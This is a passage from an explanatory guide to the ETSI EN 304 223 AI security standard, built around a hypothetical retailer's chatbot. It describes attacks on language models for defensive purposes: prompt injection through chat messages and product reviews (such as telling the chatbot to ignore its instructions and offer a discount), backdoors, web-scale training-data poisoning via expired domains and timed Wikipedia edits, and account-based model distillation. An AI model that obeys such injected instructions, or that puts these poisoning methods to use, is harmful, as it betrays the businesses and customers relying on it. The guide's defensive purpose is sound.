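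- a technology company that develops a model for text, sound and images and sells access to it
- a small organisation that develops a language model for legal work and releases it openly

The guide is a Technical Report, so it isn't binding, and an organisation can meet a provision without using the suggested measures. Following the suggestions doesn't prove conformity either, because the guide doesn't cover how to verify it. ETSI wrote the guide for the Technical Specification, but it can still be used with the EN, which has the same provisions.

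In one version of the chatbot scenario, a small retailer's chatbot answers shopping questions, recommends products and tracks orders. ETSI describes this case in one sentence, so the details here are hypothetical. Suppose the retailer sells outdoor clothing and has written software that passes customers' questions to the model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The model runs on the model company's servers. With each question, the software also sends a system prompt containing the retailer's standing instructions.

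| Who | Role | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Developer | It created the chatbot, though not the model |
| Retailer | System Operator | It runs and maintains the chatbot on its website |
| Retailer | Data Custodian | It controls access to its customer and order records |
| Model company | Developer and Data Custodian | It created the model and controls the training data |
| Customers | End-users | They use the chatbot |
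| Someone who receives a gift order | Affected Entity, in the likely sense | Their address is in the records, but they don't use the chatbot |

### Principle 1: training staff

Employees who have never heard of prompt injection are unlikely to notice it or design against it. ETSI therefore requires organisations to include AI security in their cybersecurity training, tailor it to each employee's role and review it regularly. Organisations must also require all staff to stay aware of the latest AI-related threats and any proposed countermeasures, and they must train programmers in secure coding and design for AI. ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, announcing new threats through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters, so that the announcements reach all staff.

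Read literally, "all staff" includes the retailer's warehouse workers, who may never use the chatbot. But ETSI suggests modest measures for small organisations. Such organisations can keep a log of important developments, such as a new edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks to LLM applications, and discuss them in knowledge-sharing sessions. Code reviews and mentoring can serve as training for programmers. "Regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

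### Principle 2: deciding what to build and with whom

Before creating an AI system, a Developer or System Operator has to document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and its plans for reducing them. This is meant to prevent unnecessary or unsuitable systems, which add complexity and give attackers more to attack. For simple summaries, ETSI suggests considering a specialised algorithm instead of an LLM. The retailer could handle order tracking with an ordinary web form, so only the product advice could justify an LLM.

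If a Developer has a Data Custodian in its own organisation, it has to include them in discussions of what data the system needs. Data Custodians have to ensure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. For example, a public chatbot trained on old customer emails might reveal someone's address to a stranger. This requirement covers only data that the system "was trained on", so the order records that the retailer's chatbot looks up fall under the provision on permissions instead.

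Weak security at a supplier can make its customers vulnerable too. Developers and System Operators must therefore assess the AI-specific risks of any external component, such as a model or dataset, and carry out due diligence on external providers. In the guide, ETSI suggests asking providers for evidence that they follow the requirements. If no evidence is available, a small organisation can study the provider's documentation and record what it finds. This is probably the realistic option for the retailer, which has little bargaining power over a large model company.

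Developers also have to keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts, because untraceable changes make incidents hard to investigate. If the chatbot promised everyone free delivery, the retailer could check whether someone had edited the system prompt. Finally, organisations should encourage employees to report security risks, which is the only provision under Principle 2 that contains no requirement.

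### Withstanding attacks, unexpected inputs and failures

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that the design and implementation of their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure.

An adversarial attack could be a message telling the chatbot to ignore its instructions and offer a 90% discount. An unexpected input could be an innocent mistake, such as a customer entering an order number from another shop, and the chatbot shouldn't respond by inventing a delivery date. A system failure could be an outage at the model company, which the retailer could prepare for by keeping an order-tracking page that works without the chatbot.

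ETSI doesn't define "withstand", but it can hardly mean that every attack has to fail, because ETSI acknowledges in provision 5.1.3-4 that AI systems will remain at higher risk despite the controls. ETSI also explains in the guide that organisations can't always prevent breaches, so they need several layers of defence and a plan for responding when some fail. This suggests that the retailer could conform even if an attacker sometimes got an embarrassing answer out of the chatbot, as long as the attacker couldn't also get money or customer data. If the only defence were a line in the system prompt telling the model to ignore hostile instructions, the chatbot probably wouldn't conform.

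ETSI suggests documenting each security control in the design and linking it to a test that checks whether it works. The design should also include monitoring and recovery.

### Granting only the necessary permissions

When an AI system connects to other systems or data sources, provision 5.1.2-6 requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that it has only the permissions it needs to function and that the risks of those permissions have been assessed. Limiting permissions this way is known as least privilege, and companies have long applied it to employees' accounts.

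The rule matters for AI because attackers can manipulate a system and because, as ETSI points out, its actions are not fully predictable. The UK government's earlier guide also warned that "extreme care must be taken" when giving such systems accounts or other access. ETSI left this out, perhaps because it doesn't allow "must" in Technical Reports.

The retailer could decide on these permissions:

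| Possible permission | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the product catalogue and stock levels | Yes | Recommendations depend on them |
| Read the status of orders | Only the logged-in customer's | Tracking depends on it |
| Read addresses and payment details | No | Tracking works without them |
| Change or cancel orders | No | Customers can do this in their accounts |
| Issue discounts or refunds | No | Attackers could profit, and the chatbot's functions don't require it |
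| Send emails | No | Attackers could use them for fraud |

The retailer should enforce these limits outside the model. If the chatbot could read every order but was instructed to discuss only the customer's own, an attacker might get it to ignore those instructions. It is safer for the order database to check who has logged in and return only that customer's orders, whatever the chatbot requests. This also fits the wording of the provision, which concerns permissions "on other systems".

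Permissions that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together. A chatbot that can read customer records and send emails could email the records to an attacker. ETSI therefore recommends considering what would happen if a system used its connections in the wrong order or for unintended purposes. It also suggests showing a security specialist the full list of connections and permissions and asking what harm they could cause. This review is manageable for a shopping chatbot but harder for AI agents, which usually need many more permissions to be useful.

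### Principle 3: modelling the threats

Threat modelling means working out how someone could attack a system and what to do about it. Provision 5.1.3-1 requires a threat analysis but only recommends covering attacks specific to AI. ETSI warns that traditional threat models can overlook such attacks.

Provision 5.1.3-1.1 also requires organisations to address any security risks that arise when they add or change a setting, at any stage of the system's life. For example, if the retailer let customers comment on the chatbot's answers, attackers could try to inject instructions through the comment field. This requirement goes further than ETSI's definition of threat modelling, which mentions only the design and development phases.

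In the guide, ETSI recommends recording the likelihood and severity of each threat and choosing countermeasures from public catalogues such as OWASP's AI Exchange or MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems. A simple threat model for the retailer might look like this:

| Threat | Likelihood | Severity | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer tells the chatbot to promise a huge discount | High | Low | The checkout calculates prices without the chatbot |
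| Someone hides instructions in a product review that the chatbot reads | Medium | Medium | Filter the reviews and block links to other websites |
| Someone tries to look up other people's orders | High | High | The database returns only the logged-in customer's orders |
| Someone uploads an image containing hidden instructions | Medium | Medium | Block image uploads |
| The model contains a backdoor | Low | High | Check the supplier, monitor answers and be able to switch the chatbot off |

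The ratings are judgments, and another retailer could reasonably choose different ones.

Provision 5.1.3-1 gives three attacks as examples, all of which concern training data. The retailer doesn't train the model, so these attacks are mainly the model company's problem. Of the entries in the table, only the backdoor is closely related to them. If the retailer copied ETSI's examples, it would miss prompt injection, its more likely problem, and spend most of its analysis on threats it can do little about.

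### Removing or restricting unnecessary functions

Provision 5.1.3-1.2 requires Developers to manage the risks of model functions that the system doesn't need. These unused functions give attackers more ways to break into the system. ETSI gives the example of a multimodal model, which can handle several types of data such as text, images and sound, in a system that uses only one type.

For a text-based customer service chatbot, ETSI suggests blocking features such as speech recognition. It also suggests that model companies offer a separate API for text, so that customers can more easily avoid the other functions. A retailer running such a chatbot can also make its own software reject images and audio before they reach the model.

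Unnecessary text functions are harder to block. A general-purpose LLM can also write computer code and give medical advice, and the retailer can't remove these abilities from a model it doesn't control. But the provision only requires Developers to "manage" the risks. The retailer could tell the model to discuss only shopping, filter out answers on other subjects and accept that some will get through.

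The duty applies only to Developers. A company that bought a finished chatbot and didn't adapt it would be only a System Operator, so this provision wouldn't apply to it. The company would still have to consider unused functions as part of its general duty to manage security risks.

### Weighing controls against cost

Threat models usually contain more risks than a company can afford to eliminate. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires System Operators to apply controls to the risks they have identified, but lets them consider the cost and their "corporate risk tolerance", meaning how much risk they are willing to accept. ETSI suggests scoring each risk by likelihood and impact so that companies can deal with the most serious ones first.

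The retailer might accept that customers will sometimes get the chatbot to write a rude poem, because preventing this completely would cost more than the embarrassment. Letting strangers look up orders would be much harder to justify, since a login check is cheap and the potential harm is serious.

The main weakness of this provision is that the company sets its own risk tolerance, although its customers may suffer much of the damage. A careless retailer could decide that protecting customers' addresses wasn't worth the money. ETSI sets no minimum level of protection here, but other provisions limit the retailer's freedom. For example, the requirements to withstand attacks and restrict permissions contain no exception for cost. Data protection law also applies whatever the company's risk tolerance.

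### Passing on threats that remain

When Developers can't resolve a security threat, provision 5.1.3-2 requires them to tell System Operators, so that the operators can include it in their own threat models. System Operators then have to inform End-users, who may not otherwise know that they need to protect themselves. ETSI recommends giving detailed descriptions of the risks, their potential impacts and what to do about them.

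In the retailer's case, the model company might warn in its API documentation that hidden instructions can manipulate the model. The retailer would then add product reviews to its threat model. It could also put a notice above the chat window telling customers that the chatbot can be manipulated, that they should never enter card details and that only the checkout price counts. Developers can't reliably prevent prompt injection, so this duty probably applies to almost every company that offers an LLM chatbot.

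A short notice would satisfy the requirement, because the details are only recommended. Keeping some of them private may also be safer, because a precise description of an unsolved weakness can help attackers. The provision doesn't address this conflict.

The last two provisions under Principle 3 are recommendations. If an outside company is responsible for a risk in a System Operator's infrastructure, the operator should get assurance that the company can deal with it. Developers and System Operators should also monitor their infrastructure continuously, because new attacks can defeat existing controls.

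### Principle 4: human responsibility

ETSI recommends designing AI systems so that people can oversee them. It also recommends making outputs easy to assess, for example by having the system explain them. Without these features, people may be unable to recognise or correct a wrong decision. But a company can omit both and still conform to the standard.

The only requirement, provision 5.1.4-3, applies when a company relies on human oversight to reduce a risk ("where human oversight is a risk control"). Its Developers or System Operators must then design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight effective. This is meant to prevent oversight that is only a formality. For example, an employee who has to approve hundreds of decisions a day with little information will probably approve nearly all of them. In the guide, ETSI warns against overburdening reviewers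 and against interfaces that condition people to click "approve".

ETSI describes two ways to keep a person in control of an AI system. With an override, the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the action. ETSI gives the example of a chatbot that books appointments or orders office supplies, where mistakes have a low to moderate impact. With manual release, the system acts only after a person approves the action. ETSI chooses this for a chatbot that offers customers personalised packages, because of the legal and reputational risks.

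The discounts are more like the personalised packages, so the retailer chooses manual release. The chatbot can propose a discount, but only an employee can issue it. This makes human oversight a risk control, so provision 5.1.4-3 applies. The retailer could build a review screen that shows the conversation, the customer's previous orders and the proposed discount. It could test the screen by adding fake proposals that employees should reject. If employees approved most of the fakes, the retailer would need to improve the screen or reduce the workload. ETSI similarly suggests checking a sample of the job applicants that a hiring chatbot flagged as unsuitable, to see whether the human reviewers decided correctly.

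A company can conform without any human oversight of its AI system, because this requirement applies only if the company uses human oversight as a control. If it doesn't, it must reduce the risk in another way or decide to tolerate it. This flexibility makes sense for systems that act too fast for human review, such as a filter that checks thousands of payments a second.

The other two provisions under Principle 4 are recommendations. Developers should verify that the system includes the security controls the Data Custodian specified, such as deleting the retailer's chat logs after 30 days. Developers and System Operators should also tell End-users about prohibited uses, because people might otherwise try them without realising the risk. For a chatbot that summarises documents, ETSI suggests warning users at the start of each conversation not to upload classified internal documents.

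## What does it require when an AI system is built and tested?

Principles 5 to 9 of EN 304 223 cover assets, infrastructure, the supply chain, documentation and testing. Of their 31 provisions, 22 include at least one requirement and the other nine contain only recommendations. All six provisions on the supply chain include requirements, but four of the six on testing contain only recommendations.

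| Purpose | Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking assets and controlling access | Inventory (5.2.1-1); version control and authentication (5.2.1-2); review of access controls (5.2.2-1); separate development environments (5.2.2-3) | Cloud contracts that support compliance (5.2.2-6) |
| Protecting data and models | Protection of sensitive data (5.2.1-4); checks on data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1); protection of confidential training data and model weights (5.2.1-4.2); controls on APIs (5.2.2-2) | None |
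| Preparing for incidents | Disaster recovery plans that cover attacks on AI (5.2.1-3); policy for reporting vulnerabilities (5.2.2-4); incident and recovery plans (5.2.2-5) | Ability to restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1) |
| Using other people's models and components | Secure supply chain processes (5.2.3-1); justification, controls and disclosure for poorly documented components (5.2.3-2 to -2.2); re-run evaluations (5.2.3-3); notice of model updates (5.2.3-4) | None |
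| Keeping records | Records of design and maintenance plans (5.2.4-1); hashes (5.2.4-1.2); origin of public training data (5.2.4-2) | Security details (5.2.4-1.1); address and date of training data (5.2.4-2.1); log of prompt changes (5.2.4-3) |
| Testing | Security testing before release (5.2.5-1) and before deployment (5.2.5-2) | Independent testers (5.2.5-2.1); sharing of findings (5.2.5-3); checks on what outputs give away or allow (5.2.5-4 and -4.1) |

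### Assets, access and incidents

Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians have to keep an inventory of their assets and how they depend on one another. For the outdoor clothing retailer, this would include the chatbot's software, libraries, system prompt, product catalogue and model version. If someone discovers a flaw in a library, the retailer can quickly check the inventory to see whether its chatbot is affected.

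These organisations also need processes and tools to track versions of their assets and protect them. Anyone who can edit the system prompt can change what the chatbot tells every customer. In the guide, ETSI suggests giving only particular staff access to the prompt, and alerting administrators when someone changes a part that contains safeguards. Provision 5.2.4-3 only recommends a log of such changes, but a retailer without one would struggle to meet provision 5.1.2-3, which requires an audit trail covering the prompts.

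Developers must keep the environments where they develop and tune models separate from the live system. They must keep non-public training data only in the training and development environments, so a break-in at the live system shouldn't expose it.

An organisation's duty to check and clean data depends on what data it can access. The retailer can't inspect the model's training data, but it can filter customers' messages and product reviews. The model company has to check the training data, and ETSI suggests using automated scripts that look for bias, offensive language and duplicates. These scripts could easily miss a poisoned document that looks like ordinary text.

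Developers and System Operators must also create, test and maintain plans for managing incidents and recovering from them. ETSI suggests switching to a second provider or falling back on prewritten answers, and the retailer could do either if the model company had an outage. The standard only recommends being able to restore a known good state. The guide explains that restoration isn't always possible and that a Developer may have to train a new model. The retailer can restore its own prompt and catalogue from backups, but not a model version that the model company has withdrawn.

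Finally, both groups must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. A small organisation could give an email address and promise to reply within 48 hours.

### Checking a model file with a hash

Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires Developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others. Suppose a law firm downloads a legal language model that a small organisation has released openly. The check has four steps:

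1. The organisation runs the finished model file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters.
2. It publishes the code.
3. The law firm downloads the model and runs the same function on its copy.
4. The firm compares the two codes. If they differ, its copy isn't the file that the organisation released, and the firm shouldn't use it.

Even a tiny change to a file produces a completely different SHA-256 hash. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as an existing one. An attacker who adds a backdoor to the copy of a file on a download site will therefore change its hash.

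If the published hash is on the same site as the file, the attacker may be able to replace both. ETSI suggests also publishing the hash on the organisation's website and in its code repository, so that the attacker would have to alter several sites. A digital signature offers stronger protection because only the holder of a secret key can create it. EN 304 223 doesn't require signatures, but *AI Data Security* (2025), issued by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends signing training datasets and every later revision.

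A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not that either is safe. If the organisation unknowingly trained its model on poisoned documents, the backdoor was in the file when the organisation calculated the hash, so the law firm's copy would match and contain the same backdoor. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack either, because an interrupted download or a newer version also changes the hash.

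The retailer can't use this check because it receives answers through an API and never gets the model file, so ETSI marks the provision as not applicable to the chatbot. The retailer has to trust the model company to run the version it advertises. The model company would keep hashes of each version internally and provide them when another firm, such as a cloud platform, hosts the model.

### Tracing a poisoned web page

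Developers who train on public data have to document how they obtained it, where it came from and how they use it in the model. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording at least the source, such as the address of a web page, and the date and time of collection.

Suppose a researcher reports in June that a page on a hiking forum contained poisoned text from 3 to 9 March. The model company searches its records for the page's address and finds two entries:

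| Page | Obtained | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Forum page on boots | 14 January, 09:12 | Training of version 3 |
| Forum page on boots | 5 March, 22:40 | Training of version 4 |

The second date falls within the reported period, so version 4 probably learned from the poisoned text. The company can warn System Operators, test the model for the reported behaviour and decide whether to withdraw it. Version 3 appears unaffected.

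Without the dates, the company would have to suspect both versions. If it had recorded only "forum posts from a public web crawl", it couldn't tell whether it had collected the page at all. Such a vague entry might still satisfy the requirement to document where the data came from, because the standard only recommends recording the address and date. A Developer that wants to trace an attack therefore has to record more than the standard requires.

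Even a complete record of this kind doesn't show what the page contained, so the company has to rely on the researcher's dates for when the page changed, and those could be wrong. If the attacker had changed the page in early January and nobody noticed until March, the company would wrongly clear version 3.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that exploit changing content. The first targets datasets that are lists of image addresses and captions. Each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the list was compiled. An attacker can buy website names that have since expired and put different images at the same addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million. A developer that recorded the list's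 original date instead of its own download date would look at the wrong version of the page.

The second attack targets datasets built from regular copies of a website. English Wikipedia made such copies on the 1st and 20th of each month, each taking nearly a day and covering the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could make a malicious edit shortly before Wikipedia copied an article, and the edit would remain in the copy even if a volunteer soon reversed it. Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, estimated that attackers could poison 6.5% of the articles this way, but expected measures such as bans to reduce the figure. The copies don't list when each article was copied, so a developer that recorded only the date couldn't tell whether it had collected an edit that lasted 40 minutes.

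Keeping the downloaded text is the most reliable solution, because the developer can then check what it trained on. Storage costs, privacy and copyright can make this difficult. Keeping a hash of each page takes little space, but it helps only if the person reporting the attack can supply an exact copy of the poisoned page.

Dataset makers can also publish hashes of the original content, so that developers can reject anything that has changed. The makers of six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied began doing this after the researchers contacted them. But websites often change images for innocent reasons, such as resizing, and the hashes then no longer match. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer that rejected the rest would lose 62% of the images still available.

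The training-data records need protection as well, since an insider could delete the entry for a poisoned page. The NSA recommends a signed database where people can add entries but can't change old ones. EN 304 223 has no such rule for these records, although its general duty to secure assets could cover them.

### Slowing attackers with query limits

A Developer that offers an API to outside customers or collaborators must apply controls against attacks through it. Provision 5.2.2-2 gives query rate limits as an example. These are most useful against attacks that need many queries, such as copying a model by collecting its answers.

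The minimum time for an attack is the number of queries it needs, divided by the daily limit per account and by the number of accounts. For a hypothetical attack that needs one million queries, this gives:

| Accounts | Limit of 1,000 queries a day | Limit of 10,000 queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 days | 100 days |
| 10 | 100 days | 10 days |
| 100 | 10 days | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 2.4 hours |

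At the lower limit, the attack takes almost three years with one account, by which time the model will probably be out of date, but it takes only a day with 1,000 accounts. The guide suggests a limit of "X requests per minute per user" but doesn't give a value for X. A limit of 60 requests a minute would allow 86,400 a day, enough for a single account to finish in under 12 days.

Some attackers have had far more than 1,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Anthropic's model Claude and train their own models on them. The accounts generated over 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each. If the work had been divided equally among the accounts, a daily limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would have let the companies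 finish in one day.

However, the average hides large differences. Moonshot generated over 3.4 million exchanges with only hundreds of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged thousands of exchanges each. The same limit would have delayed Moonshot by at least a few days.

Strict query limits also affect honest customers. If 2,000 shoppers a day each send the retailer's chatbot five messages, the retailer needs 10,000 queries a day from one account. The model company can't give every customer a low limit, so it needs other ways to spot attackers. Anthropic looks for coordinated activity across accounts and has tightened its identity checks for some types of account. ETSI similarly recommends monitoring for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in repetitive queries.

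The retailer should limit the number of messages each visitor can send, because attackers could otherwise use its chatbot to query the underlying model at the retailer's expense. The provision mentions only APIs, but according to the guide, limits can also be useful for other interfaces.

### Using other people's models and components

Developers and System Operators have to follow secure supply chain processes. In the guide, ETSI recommends approved suppliers, lists of software components and regular scans for known vulnerabilities. For the chatbot, it suggests fixing critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and minor ones within 30. It also notes that ordinary component lists cover software libraries but not models or datasets, and that equivalents for AI are still developing.

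If a System Operator uses a model or component that isn't well documented or secured, provisions 5.2.3-2 to -2.2 set three conditions:

- The System Operator must be able to justify the choice in writing.
- Developers and System Operators must assess the risks and have controls to reduce them.
- The System Operator must share the documentation with End-users in an accessible way.

The guide illustrates this with the software company that sells fraud detection. The company finds a model on a public website that raises fewer false alarms than any other, but the model has no documentation and its developer can't provide details. The company records how the model compares with the alternatives and scans the model file for malicious code that could run when someone opens it. It then introduces the model gradually, starting with low-risk cases, and hires former members of the model's development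 team to help with testing. It also explains the choice and the risks to the first group of customers.

A company can justify using an obscure model without showing that it had no alternative. The standard gives the lack of another supplier only as an example of a reason, and in the guide ETSI also accepts better performance. The provisions therefore do little to stop companies from using obscure models, but they make it harder to hide the decision from users.

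The standard doesn't define "well-documented". A commercial model may come with detailed instructions for programmers but little information about its training data. If the retailer concluded that this wasn't enough, it would have to write a justification and share it with its shoppers. The wording allows companies to treat instructions and a summary of the model's limitations as sufficient, and many probably will.

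Developers and System Operators must also "re-run evaluations" on released models that they intend to use. The maker's published results may not apply to a system with a different prompt and different data. For instance, the retailer could keep a set of 100 messages designed to manipulate the chatbot. If the current model resists 96 of them and a new version resists only 81, the retailer could delay the switch or add filters. The standard doesn't set a pass mark.

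ETSI is more lenient in the guide, which says that chatbot makers can consult external evaluations instead of conducting their own. But re-running an evaluation ordinarily means more than reading someone else's results, so a retailer that relied on this advice might not meet the requirement. Running 100 saved messages is cheap, so the retailer has little reason to take that risk.

System Operators have to tell End-users before updating a model. The guide suggests at least one month's notice and a chance to try the new version. The retailer can give this notice only if the model company tells it about the update early enough.

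### Testing

Developers must ensure that every model, application and system they release to System Operators or End-users has been tested as part of a security assessment. System Operators must then test the system, with support from Developers, before deploying it. The retailer is both a Developer and a System Operator, so it has both duties, although it could cover them in one programme of tests.

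The standard doesn't specify which tests to run or how many. It recommends independent testers with relevant technical skills but doesn't require them, so the people who built a system can also test it, though they may overlook weaknesses they missed while building it. ETSI may have made independent testing only a recommendation because it costs money. It suggests that small organisations that release open models ask volunteers from the open-source community to test them, and hire experts if funds allow.

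ETSI's technical report *Security Testing of AI* (2024) gives several reasons why testing AI is harder than testing ordinary software. Testers should examine the training data as well as the model. A system that keeps learning can answer the same question differently later, and its security can deteriorate after it has passed a test. Testers don't always know the right answer in advance, which makes it hard to decide whether the system has passed.

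The retailer can avoid some of this difficulty by testing the system's actions instead of its wording. Testers can check definitively whether the database returned another customer's order, but they have to judge whether the chatbot's advice on boots was subtly manipulated. The retailer can also ask for the order in 20 different ways, in several languages and with instructions hidden in a product review, and check that the database never returns it.

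The retailer needs to test the complete chatbot, including its connections to the website and databases. ETSI notes that security testing should go beyond individual components. A model that performs well on its own could still expose customers' data if the retailer connected it carelessly.

Provisions 5.2.5-4 and 5.2.5-4.1 recommend checking whether a model's outputs reveal non-public information about the model or its training data, or give people unintended influence over the system. The retailer could try to make the chatbot repeat its system prompt. For the fraud detector, ETSI suggests showing broad risk levels instead of exact scores, which could help criminals work out how the model makes its decisions.

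### What the retailer needs from the model company

The large model provider in the guide's scenario has much more to test than the retailer. ETSI suggests testing whether attackers can copy the model, recover memorised training data or bypass its safeguards, and recommends red teaming by people from several disciplines. The provider would also keep records of all its public training data, store the model's weights in isolation and give System Operators detailed reports of its test results.

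The retailer can't do this work itself, so it depends on information from the model company:

| Subject | What the retailer can test | What it needs from the model company |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hostile messages and reviews in its own chatbot | Known weaknesses and earlier test results |
| Customer data | Access to orders and accounts | How the company stores and uses conversations |
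| Poisoned training data | Unusual answers, but not triggers it doesn't know about | Sources of the data and any known poisoning |
| Model updates | Its saved test messages on each new version | Version numbers, advance notice and a preview |

Under principles 8 and 9, sharing much of this information is optional. Developers must document their system design and maintenance plans, but ETSI only recommends that they share these documents and test findings. Developers must also record the origin of public training data, but no provision requires them to show customers the records. The main exception is that principle 3 requires Developers to tell System Operators about security threats that the Developers can't resolve.

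NSA asks for more, recommending that makers of foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) provide assurances about their data sources and certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. Such a certificate would give the maker a reason to check its records when someone reports an attack, though it wouldn't rule out undiscovered poisoning.

As part of its due diligence, the retailer can compare what model companies publish and choose one that offers test results, fixed model versions and advance notice of changes.

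## What does it require once a system is in use or retired?

EN 304 223 is stricter about informing users than about monitoring the system. Four of the five provisions on communication (Principle 10) are requirements, but three of the four on monitoring (Principle 12) are only recommendations. Half of the provisions on updates (Principle 11) and both provisions on disposal (Principle 13) are requirements.

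| Subject | Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Information on their data (5.3.1-1); guidance (5.3.1-2); limitations and failure modes (5.3.1-2.1); news of security updates (5.3.1-2.2) | Support during and after incidents (5.3.1-3) |
| Updates | Patches where possible (5.4.1-1); contingency plans (5.4.1-1.1) | New security tests after major updates (5.4.1-2); help for System Operators in evaluating changes (5.4.1-3) |
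| Monitoring | Logs (5.4.2-1) | Analysis of logs (5.4.2-2); monitoring of internal states (5.4.2-3) and performance (5.4.2-4) |
| Disposal | Secure disposal on transfer (5.5.1-1); secure deletion on shutdown (5.5.1-2) | None |

### Informing users

System Operators have to tell End-users where and how the system will use, access and store their data. ETSI's examples are retraining a model on the data and letting employees or partners review it. An outside Developer has to give the System Operator this information. The outdoor clothing retailer sends every question to the model company's servers, so it can't write an accurate notice by itself. The notice might say that the retailer keeps conversations for 30 days, that its support staff may read them and that the model company doesn't train on them. The provision doesn't require the retailer to offer shoppers a choice about these uses.

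System Operators must also give End-users guidance on using the system, including its limitations and how it may fail. In the guide, ETSI suggests telling users that a chatbot can struggle with complex or ambiguous questions and directing them to a person when the answer matters. The retailer could warn that its chatbot sometimes invents product features and advise anyone buying equipment for a winter climb to check with an employee.

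System Operators have to inform End-users of security updates without waiting for them to ask. The guide's examples are a recruitment chatbot that stops accepting Word documents and another chatbot that loses its email function after a prompt injection attack. The provision sets no deadline, so a company can switch off a dangerous function immediately and explain the change afterwards. But provision 5.2.3-4 requires notice before a change of model, with no exception for emergencies. A retailer that had to replace a compromised model within the hour would still need to post a short notice first.

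ETSI recommends helping people during and after a security incident but doesn't require it. It also recommends documenting the process and agreeing it in contracts with End-users. The retailer could include the process in its terms of sale, but those wouldn't cover someone who receives a gift order and has no contract with the shop.

### What it means to patch a model

Developers must provide security patches "where possible" and notify System Operators, who must deliver the patches to End-users. A retailer that runs a chatbot on its website installs the patch on its own servers, so shoppers don't have to do anything. The guide suggests patching a chatbot's software packages every week.

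The model itself has no faulty line of code to replace. Developers and System Operators therefore change something around the model, or the Developer trains it further. Suppose attackers discover that text in product reviews can control the retailer's chatbot. There are four possible responses:

| Change | Who can make it | Intended effect | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Retailer or model company | Blocks reviews that look like instructions | Attackers can reword them, and the filter may block honest reviews |
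| System prompt | Retailer | Tells the model to treat reviews only as information | The model may follow the hidden instruction anyway |
| Permissions | Retailer | Stops the chatbot from reading reviews | Shoppers lose answers based on reviews |
| Further training | Model company | Makes the model less likely to obey such text | It is expensive, can alter other behaviour and may not work fully |

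Only the change in permissions closes this route completely, and it does so by removing a feature. Both of the guide's examples of security updates for chatbots work this way.

When no update is possible, Developers need other ways to reduce the risk. For an outdated chatbot tied to an old customer database, ETSI suggests limiting the number of queries and logging more activity. The maker of an openly released model can publish a corrected version but can't replace the copies that others have already downloaded. ETSI suggests advising customers who can't upgrade to run the old model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do.

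### Why a major update needs new tests

An update can change a system's behaviour in ways nobody intended. *AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing business AI systems, warns that a new model may respond differently to the same prompt, for example by following some instructions more strictly. A system prompt that kept one version under control may therefore fail with the next. ETSI recommends that Developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests, but it doesn't define "major".

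Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, tried 25 programming prompts on seven versions of Anthropic's Claude, running each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed stable, but results varied on tasks that required a strict data format. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, which could break a program expecting the old format. With Sonnet 4, a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, although the model's name hadn't changed. The researchers suspect Anthropic changed the model without announcing it, but chance may also explain the failure, since repeated runs of the same prompt gave varying results. The experiment shows that such regressions occur, but it was too small and too reliant on manual work to show how common they are.

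The recommendation to retest overlaps with mandatory requirements. Developers must already test every model they release to others, so they must carry out a new security assessment if an update counts as a release. A Developer could argue that it doesn't. The retailer would find it harder to avoid retesting, because it must re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use.

This requires time with both versions. ETSI recommends that Developers offer previews and "versioned APIs", which let customers choose a particular version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a paper on common mistakes in software that uses LLMs, gives an example from OpenAI. A program that requests "gpt-4o" gets whichever version OpenAI currently assigns to that name, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" always refers to the same one. Requesting a fixed version only postpones the change, because providers retire versions within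 12 to 18 months of their general release, according to *AI Assurance*.

Suppose the model company announces that version 5 will replace version 4 in three months. The retailer sends 200 saved messages to both and records the type of outcome each time: an answer, a refusal, a transfer to an employee or an order lookup. *RADE* (2026), a paper on the safe deployment of LLM systems, has a simple measure for comparing the results:

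D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces for message x, so D is the probability that the outcome changes between versions. If 12 of the 200 outcomes change, the retailer estimates D as 12/200, or 6%. The retailer finds that version 5 refuses eight hostile requests that version 4 answered, but answers four that version 4 refused. A single score would show only a net improvement of four, not the new weaknesses. The retailer adds a filter for those four requests, tests again, gives shoppers a month's notice and switches to version 5.

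D wouldn't change if both versions answered a question about boots but version 5 recommended the wrong pair, so the retailer has to check the content of the answers separately.

### Keeping logs and reading them

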